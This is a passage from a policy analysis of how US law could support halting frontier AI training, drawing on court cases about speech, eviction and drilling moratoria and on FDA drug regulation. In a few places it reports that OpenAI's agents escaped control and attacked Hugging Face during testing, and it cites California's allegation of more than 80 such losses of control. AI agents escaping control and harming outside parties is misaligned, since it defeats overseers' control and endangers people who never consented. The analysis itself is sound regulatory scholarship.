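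Under this test, a training run looks mostly functional, because the engineers' code directs chips to produce a file of weights. A paper explaining the algorithm would be expressive. Mark and Scher similarly conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans convey ideas between architects and engineers but whose lift shafts and fire exits are not speech.

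Their argument about weights is less secure than they suggest. They rely on *Bernstein* for the view that the First Amendment does not protect object code, the machine-readable form of a program. But the Third Circuit points out that the *Bernstein* court gave no opinion on that question, for lack of evidence. The *Corley* court presumed that object code was protected when programmers used it to communicate with other programmers. A developer that publishes weights so that other researchers can study them could claim the same protection.

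The Third Circuit's decision does not bind federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). By early December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

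The speech objection is weakest against a halt on training and stronger against measures that affect a model's users. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a language model, both because it is the user's own speech and because listeners have rights. They cite the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's point that the First Amendment covers even foreign propaganda and the words of the dead, for the sake of people who want to hear them. If the government withdrew a released model, millions of users could object that they had lost a means of speaking and a source of information, whereas stopping an unfinished training run would take away nothing they already had. Limits on a company's internal use of its models fall in between, since its staff also read and write with them.

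### When a permit resembles censorship

If a court did find that training or release was speech, requiring a permit would be a prior restraint, a restriction that applies before anyone speaks. Courts distrust these restraints because they let an official silence a speaker without proving harm.

Mark and Scher distinguish an outright ban on publication, which courts presume unconstitutional, from a licensing system, which can survive if it has certain safeguards. Officials must follow clear standards and decide promptly, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. Courts relax these requirements for rules that don't depend on what someone is saying, such as permit requirements for using a park.

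Drug law helps the FDA most by letting it impose a clinical hold solely because information is missing. A pause law that copied this ground would make developers prove that their training runs were safe. A court applying the rules for licensing speech might strike that clause down, because those rules require the government to justify a refusal. The clause would probably survive if the court regarded training as conduct.

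Much depends on what triggers the halt. A limit of 10²⁶ operations applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on chemistry. A safety test for whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to classify, because the examiner judges the content of the model's answers. If a court treats the test as a restriction on content, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard known as "strict scrutiny".

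Few laws pass strict scrutiny, but Mark and Scher find a helpful precedent in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving "material support" to designated terrorist groups, even though the plaintiffs wanted only to teach two such groups law and conflict resolution. The government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a judge would accept the danger of biological weapons more readily than the danger of losing control of a model, which may seem too abstract.

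A long pause might need limits on AI research, which would be the hardest to defend in court because they would stop people from publishing ideas. Mark and Scher expect courts to require proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge did bar a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. The government also had evidence in that case of what a hydrogen bomb could do, while for AI research it would have to predict what a new training method might make possible.

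Developers may also object to reporting requirements, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case. xAI challenged a California law that makes developers post a summary of their training data, and in March 2026 a federal judge found the law likely constitutional (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). xAI also failed to show that its datasets were unusually sensitive trade secrets (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*). The lawsuit continues. A register of training runs would contain more valuable secrets than a public summary does, but Congress could let only officials read it.

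### The eviction moratorium

An agency can halt only what Congress has allowed it to, and judges look for especially clear permission when the stakes are high. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended evictions so that tenants would not move and spread the virus. It relied on a 1944 law authorising regulations that are "necessary" to stop disease spreading between states. The law lists examples such as fumigation and pest extermination, followed by "other measures".

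The Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) let a ruling against the eviction moratorium take effect. The majority read the statute's examples, such as fumigation, as a guide to what Congress had in mind, and reasoned that a ban on evictions affected the disease much less directly. It also stressed the size of the claimed power, since the moratorium covered at least 80% of the country and between 6 and 17 million tenants were at risk of eviction. Lawyers call this reasoning the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly before an agency can decide a matter of vast economic or political importance.

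Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the words were clear enough. He noted that Congress had put no limit on "other measures", and that health officials had stopped landlords from removing influenza patients in 1920, long before the law passed. His reading would suit AI, because nobody can list every future danger. But the majority rejected it, and the Court has since used the major questions doctrine to strike down a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. In its 2026 tariff decision, it again refused to find a sweeping power in general emergency language.

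An AI pause would almost certainly count as a major question. Mark and Scher point to more than $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2024. They add that after *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. That would help a developer argue that the draft SAFE AI Act lets officials slow the growth of capabilities but not stop it.

A law that expressly authorizes a pause would solve most of the problem. The majority in the eviction case concluded that "Congress must specifically authorize" any further moratorium. Congress can still describe the technology broadly, as it did when it defined biological products in terms that later covered gene therapy, but it needs to specify what officials may do, including whether they may stop a model's first training run.

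Congress must also give the agency an intelligible standard to apply, so a law that lets the agency change the compute threshold should state what the new threshold is meant to achieve. A change could take seven or eight months, because a major regulation can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in a final review. A large cluster could complete several runs in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these steps. Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", but judges read this exception narrowly. A court accepted it when aviation officials changed the rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep people considered security risks from holding pilots' licences.

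### The drilling moratorium

Even an agency with the legal power to halt an industry can lose in court if it explains its decision badly. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and started a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended all new deepwater drilling for six months, including work on 33 wells already under way. The law expressly allowed suspensions when there was a threat of serious, irreparable or immediate harm.

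Hornbeck, a company that supplied boats to the rigs, sued with other businesses, and a judge blocked the deepwater drilling moratorium 25 days after the government ordered it. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Martin Feldman of the Eastern District of Louisiana found that the government had probably acted arbitrarily. It had assumed that every deepwater rig was an imminent danger because one had failed, although nobody yet fully knew why. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. Most of the permitted rigs had passed an inspection after the explosion, and the government had not considered suspending rigs individually until they met new safety rules. Its report discussed the dangers of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the order applied below 500. The report also implied that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, when several of them opposed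 it.

Under Feldman's reasoning, a court could strike down any law that lets officials suspend four companies' training runs because one company's agents escaped. The government's best defence would be to show that the suspended runs share a feature that explains the danger. Aviation officials grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, a design that had crashed twice, and let other aircraft fly. The FDA's 2003 holds likewise covered only trials that shared the French treatment's combination of vector and cell type, which could explain the leukaemias. An order suspending every run above a certain size after one accident involving shared storage would look much more like the drilling moratorium.

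The government's defeat was also brief. According to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013), the Interior Department replaced its moratorium on 12 July with one of the same scope, supported by fuller reasons and more evidence. The department lifted the replacement on 12 October. The appeals court overturned Feldman's later finding that the department was in contempt of court, but it never decided whether he had been right about the original moratorium or whether the statute allowed a halt to the whole industry. As in Vanda's dispute with the FDA, the ruling delayed the agency, but the agency kept its halt in place by explaining it better.

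A 20-day gap like the one between the judge's ruling and the replacement order would matter more in AI than it did in offshore drilling. Within a week of the ruling, an Interior official told companies that a new moratorium was coming, so they had little reason to pay to restart their rigs. An AI developer could resume training from a saved checkpoint almost at once. In 20 days, a cluster of 100,000 chips running at the speed assumed earlier would complete about 69% of a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

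### Paying for a pause, and acting before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A developer with billions of dollars' worth of idle chips might demand compensation. This claim is a less serious threat to a pause, because a developer that won would normally receive money, not permission to resume training.

In the leading case on temporary halts, a planning agency stopped most construction on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the water. Landowners argued that any complete ban on using their property, however short, entitled them to payment. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), but left open the possibility that a moratorium could be a taking that requires payment. Courts must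 examine the facts, including the cost to the owner and what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing.

Some of those facts would favour an AI developer. The trial judge in the Tahoe case found that buyers typically held a lot for 25 years before building on it, so a 32-month delay was a small part of that time, whereas chips lose much of their value within a few years. But a developer whose training was suspended could still use its chips to serve customers with existing models. It would also have known the risk if it began the run under a permit that officials could suspend. A company that was halfway through a run when the law took effect would have a better claim.

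The result could differ if officials took possession of the chips, because the Court always requires the government to pay for property it physically seizes. An order that leaves the hardware with its owner is therefore legally safer.

Developers would also demand a hearing before losing the use of a permit. The Constitution usually requires one before the government deprives someone of property, but courts have long made an exception for urgent dangers. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Supreme Court let the FDA begin seizing a food supplement with allegedly misleading labels before its maker had a hearing, because the company could contest the seizures in court afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors immediately shut down dangerous mining operations and gave the owners a prompt hearing afterwards. These cases support stopping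 a training run by telephone, as long as the developer soon gets a real chance to contest the order. Mark and Scher consider the risk from due process claims negligible, but they advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

A developer might go further and claim a fundamental right to build AI, which the government could not take away without a very strong reason, whatever procedure it followed. A drug case suggests that this claim would fail. The Abigail Alliance, a group representing terminally ill patients, claimed a constitutional right to drugs that had passed limited safety trials but lacked FDA approval. The D.C. Circuit (2007) found no such right "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". The vote was 8 to 2, according to SCOTUSblog, and the dissenters thought the real issue was a right to save one's own life. Because the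 majority saw no fundamental right, the FDA's policy only had to be a rational way of protecting patients from potentially unsafe drugs, as InsureReinsure explains. Dying patients could not defeat the policy under that test, so a company with a commercial interest in a training run probably could not defeat a pause under it either.

But the FDA's record in court is only a partial guide to how courts would treat a law for pausing AI, because a developer can plausibly claim that its model is speech, while the patients could not plausibly claim that about swallowing a pill.

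### Drafting for a lawsuit

Congress could reduce these risks by adding a few clauses to the illustrative law described earlier. None comes from an existing bill.

> The Authority may suspend the training (including the first training run), internal use, release or continued operation of a covered model. If a court invalidates one of these powers, the others remain in force.

Congress can answer the major questions objection by naming each power in the statute. If the powers are separate, a successful speech claim by users of a released model would not also free developers to train. For the same reason, Congress should put any limits on research in a different statute.

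> To suspend a class of runs, the Authority must send each developer a separate order that identifies the shared feature, explains how it could cause harm and states why a narrower measure would not be enough.

Officials could use nearly the same text in every order, so separate orders need not slow them down much. They would also make it harder to argue that the agency had issued a general regulation without public comment. But officials who suspected a danger and could not describe how it arose might have to wait, or stop fewer runs than they wanted.

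> An order based only on missing information ends 14 days after the developer supplies what the Authority requested, unless the Authority shows that the run presents an unreasonable risk.

This clause is a compromise with the rules on licensing speech. The developer could not gain time by withholding information, but the government would eventually have to prove its case. The FDA does not face that limit, and the clause could force officials to let a training run proceed when they still did not understand it. Congress might prefer to keep the stronger power and accept a greater chance that a court would strike it down.

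## Is drug regulation a sound model for halting AI?

Drug regulation is a better model for stopping AI development than for certifying that an AI system is safe. To approve a drug, the FDA needs evidence that it works and is safe enough for a particular use, but a general-purpose AI system isn't made for one particular use. The FDA can put a trial on hold because of a single serious danger or an important gap in the sponsor's information. Most proposals for an "FDA for AI", and most objections to them, concern approval before release.

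### How the idea developed

Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department, made an early case in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) for a federal agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell or distribute them. Tutt had in mind software that drives cars, assists surgeons or runs power grids. The agency might require a self-driving system to match the safety record per mile of a typical vehicle from 2012, or approve it only for highways.

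Tutt drew on the FDA's history to urge Congress to regulate algorithms before they caused a disaster like those caused by drugs. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison used as antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a later proposal for regulating AI, the company's laboratory had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether it was toxic. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and Congress passed the 1938 Act. The thalidomide disaster led to the amendments of 1962. This history also suggests that Congress may not take Tutt's advice, since both times it acted only after drugs had harmed children.

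By 2023 people were applying the idea to frontier models. That year Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that an agency license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined lessons from the FDA for overseeing foundation models, which developers can adapt to many purposes.

*Certified Safe* sets out a full procedure, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model that a developer planned to train with more than a set amount of computing:

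- Before training, the developer obtains an authorisation that specifies the model, the timetable, the expected growth in its capabilities and the agreed safety and security measures.
- During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
- After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card that states how people may lawfully use it.

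In October 2026, after OpenAI shelved a model because of safety concerns, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said on a podcast that AI companies should have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a product. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview, Hinton estimated that drug companies do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and he wanted AI to face at least that kind of requirement.

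### Why a gate produces evidence

Supporters value pre-market approval partly because it makes companies research their products. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, but it regards producing information as one of the FDA's main achievements. It draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to investigate. Companies had to pay for the research once they could not sell a drug without evidence. The FDA also publishes information from companies' files and its own analysis, so doctors and other researchers can learn from it.

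Review before sale also makes the manufacturer prove its product safe, as the AI Now Institute explains in *What does the FDA do*. When the law applies only after harm has occurred, an agency with few staff has to find the problem and build a case, often too late to fix it. Large technology companies can treat the resulting fines as a business expense, whereas a drug company will need the FDA's approval for its next product.

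AI developers already publish more about their products than the makers of that poisonous medicine did in 1937. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Gadinis (2026) points out that every model now comes with a document describing its limits and failures. Outsiders also test some models before release. METR, an independent evaluator, had a month of access to unreleased models at four companies in spring 2026. A gate would therefore produce less new information today than it might have in 2017. But developers still decide what to disclose and whom to let in, and Gadinis complains that no independent party checks whether they followed their own procedures.

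A regulator can require good evidence only if someone knows how to produce it. *Certified Safe* lists the design of reliable experiments among its five main challenges. A legal requirement might push developers to invent better tests, as it pushed drug companies to run better trials. Until they did, a regulator would have to either approve models on weak evidence or impose a pause by refusing them all.

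### A model has no fixed use

Researchers running a drug trial specify the dose, the patients and the effects they will measure, but people can use a general-purpose AI model for tasks as different as writing a poem and attacking a computer network. The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style review works best for particular applications, such as software that screens job applicants, because a tester can check whether the product does what its maker claims. Developers of general-purpose models make few specific claims, and nobody can list in advance every harm the models might cause. The institute suggests that financial rules on systemic risk may be a better guide for regulating them.

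Testing can be unreliable even for an AI tool with a narrow purpose. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but performed far worse in hospitals.

To deal with this, *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator write a separate list of requirements for each model. Aviation officials do something similar for each new aircraft type, but they already know that its purpose is to fly. The paper acknowledges that a complete list would be hard to write for a frontier model.

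An official who only wants to halt a type of work has an easier task. In January 2003 the FDA only needed a way to identify trials like the French one, not a complete account of what retroviral vectors could do. After an accident with an AI model, officials could likewise look for training runs similar to the one that produced it.

The lack of a clear definition would also make it hard for the government to halt something as general as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process used to build AI. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban would cover a company that used a coding agent to improve its training software, or an agent that ran experiments and picked the best results. Without an answer, a developer would not know what it had to stop. Lorica finds it more practical, at least in principle, to make companies evaluate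 a model before they use it to build its successor, though someone would still have to decide what counts as safe enough.

### A catastrophe may have no early cases

In the French trial, two cases of leukaemia were enough to show a pattern because the illness is rare and doctors could examine the children's cells. The first serious accident with a frontier model, however, might be the catastrophe that regulators want to prevent.

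Finding no cases of harm is weak evidence against a rare danger. If a treatment has a probability *p* of causing an illness, the chance that *n* patients all take it without getting the illness is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% when *p* is more than about 3/*n*, so if 300 patients take the treatment and none gets the illness, researchers can rule out a risk above about 1% with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a new model had less than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer would need safe results from about 3,000 comparable models, which is more than any developer will release.

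Regulators could count smaller failures and compare the counts between companies or training methods. California, for example, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Knowing what such counts predict is harder. Eighty small escapes might be a warning of a large one, or they might show that companies usually catch problems early.

Drug law allows the FDA to act on indirect evidence of this kind, such as the signs of toxicity in dogs that it cited against Vanda. But scientists have long compared the effects of drugs in animals and people, whereas nobody has similar experience of relating a model's misbehaviour in tests to disasters outside them. An AI regulator would therefore depend more than the FDA does on the power to stop work for lack of information.

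### The people at risk have not consented

Patients who join a drug trial learn about the risks and agree to take them, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the security test during which OpenAI's agents attacked it. The AI Now Institute makes a related distinction between the users of an AI system and the people it is used on. For example, an employer may buy software to screen job applicants, and its mistakes harm the applicants, who may not know it is being used.

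This difference is a reason to control AI more strictly than drug trials. A patient may reasonably accept a risk because the treatment could also help them, but a company that runs a dangerous experiment with AI agents gets much of the benefit itself while exposing strangers to the risk. Drug law already adds a safeguard when patients cannot consent, by requiring the FDA's written authorisation for emergency research on them. Congress could require similar authorisation for training runs that put outsiders at risk.

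People who would lose from a pause have not consented to it either. They might include patients waiting for a treatment that a better model could help researchers find. A regulator cannot ask everyone affected for consent, so Congress would have to decide how much risk the public should bear. The FDA's rules offer little guidance on that because they are mainly about weighing risks and benefits for patients.

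### Models change after release

Developers update their models, and customers train them further or connect them to other software, so an approval could soon apply to a version that nobody uses. According to the AI Now Institute, even the FDA has much less power over a product once it is on the market, and the many components of an AI system make it harder to identify which one caused an injury.

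*Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, an article on medical algorithms, proposes that the FDA rely less on its own review. Developers would disclose the information behind their algorithms, and hospitals, doctors and insurers would evaluate the algorithms in use. Doctors and insurers already provide a second check on drugs, since they can refuse to prescribe or pay for them. The AI Now Institute finds few equivalents in AI, where many smaller companies depend on the largest ones for computing and are in a poor position to police them.

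Drug trials are again a closer match for AI training than drug approval is. Researchers expect to change a trial as they learn more, and sponsors tell the FDA about significant changes. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to report important changes to a training run. It would have to define "important" carefully, because developers might adjust a model far more often than researchers adjust a trial, and if they had to report every change, the regulator would struggle to spot the serious ones.

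### What a gate would cost

In R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue against licensing AI, which they call a recipe for "technological stagnation". Drug regulation shows why the harm from delay is easy to overlook. Patients injured by a bad drug can complain, but those who die before a good drug reaches the market may never have heard of it, so officials have a reason to be too cautious.

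The harm from such delay is hard to measure. American Phase 1 trials can take much longer than Chinese ones, but that difference doesn't show how the delay affects patients' health. Researchers would have to estimate how many people the delayed drugs would have helped, then subtract the injuries that the wait prevented. The same calculation would be harder for a general-purpose model, whose benefits are spread over many activities. A temporary halt on training runs that share a fault should do less harm than a requirement that delays every new model.

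Requiring approval can also protect large companies from competition. The AI Now Institute, which is sympathetic to strong regulation, accepts that the FDA's requirements have done this. A billion-dollar approval process would exclude most newcomers. The effect might be modest at first, because a leading model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build. *Certified Safe* counts the small number of such models as an advantage for the regulator. But if officials lowered the compute threshold as algorithms improved, the requirement would begin to affect smaller companies that could afford to train a model but not to get it approved.

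The regulated companies may also gain influence over the regulator. Drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and people move between the agency and the industry. In *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, the AI Now Institute warns of "check-box certification", in which companies satisfy formal requirements without becoming safer. Tutt conceded that a powerful agency could fall under the industry's influence but thought that dividing the work among many agencies would probably lead to inaction. An agency with the power to pause AI would need particular protection from industry influence if it were funded by fees, because it might have to stop work at every company that paid them. Congress could avoid this dependence by funding the agency from taxes.

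The danger of political misuse has grown since Tutt wrote. Tutt wanted a politically independent agency and suggested the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a model, partly because the president could not freely fire its director. According to Gadinis, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. A president could therefore fire an AI regulator who refused to delay a rival's model or approve a friend's.

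The FDA is part of a government department, so its leaders do not have the independence Tutt wanted either. Its holds are still harder to misuse than an informal request, because officials need legal grounds and a court can review their decision. Refusing to pass a licensing law also does not prevent political interference, since the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without one.

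Gadinis proposes that an independent body write safety standards and that auditors check whether developers meet them. The proposal is modelled on accounting, whose professional bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973. The US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise the committee's rules until it reformed, and in 2001 the board that wrote them separated from the industry. Its members became full-time and gave up their ties to accounting firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. This history also shows how much a private body depends on governments, since a regulator forced the reform and national laws made the standards binding.

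*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a private body of their own to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) suggests that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body. FINRA can end a broker's career because the law requires brokers to belong to it. If the law did not require AI developers to belong to their body, it could publish a bad test result, but the developer could release the model anyway. Tests before release would also come too late to stop training.

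### Limits that developers agree among themselves

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), the company's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared, "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as a measure of progress. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If the model gave the correct piece a probability of one in four every time, its loss would be about 1.39 and its perplexity 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely possibilities. Better predictions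 give a lower perplexity. A developer can track the loss during training, so it could stop a run when the loss reached an agreed level.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute threshold, which is that it should reflect at least some of the improvement that comes from using computing more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who points out that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from this kind of improvement.

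Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That later stage of training teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, and it does not affect the loss from the first stage. A limit on loss therefore has a serious weakness, because a company could stop at the limit and keep making the model more capable through later training.

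Even with a perfect measure, someone would still have to enforce the limits. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, describes the proposal as a way of saying that "there are no limits". That is too harsh if developers do stop until their safeguards are ready. But as Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt the limits individually, so each could abandon its promise, a freedom that a drug company does not have during a clinical hold. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues for regulation partly because AI companies have already broken voluntary commitments.

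### Preparing society for capable models

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put less weight on controlling models. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want society to become more resilient to the harm that people or AI systems might cause. One example is repairing flaws in hospital software before criminals find them. Such repairs protect hospitals whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or a copy of published weights, and an American halt would not reach the last two.

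Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing a technology can buy valuable time, but object when preserving existing arrangements becomes a goal in itself. In one of their examples, AI helps scientists discover drugs faster, but slow trials could still keep those drugs from patients. They therefore ask how to speed up testing, for instance by simulating some of it on computers, and how to redesign the institutions that oversee it. An AI regulator modeled on today's trial system would have the same delays.

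Resilience works best against dangers that people can foresee. A hospital can fix a known flaw, but it can do less to prepare for a model that escapes its developer's control and behaves in a way nobody predicted. Resilience and halts can also support each other. If a new model were unusually good at breaking into hospital networks, a three-week halt would give software companies time to write fixes, which hospitals would have to install before the halt ended.
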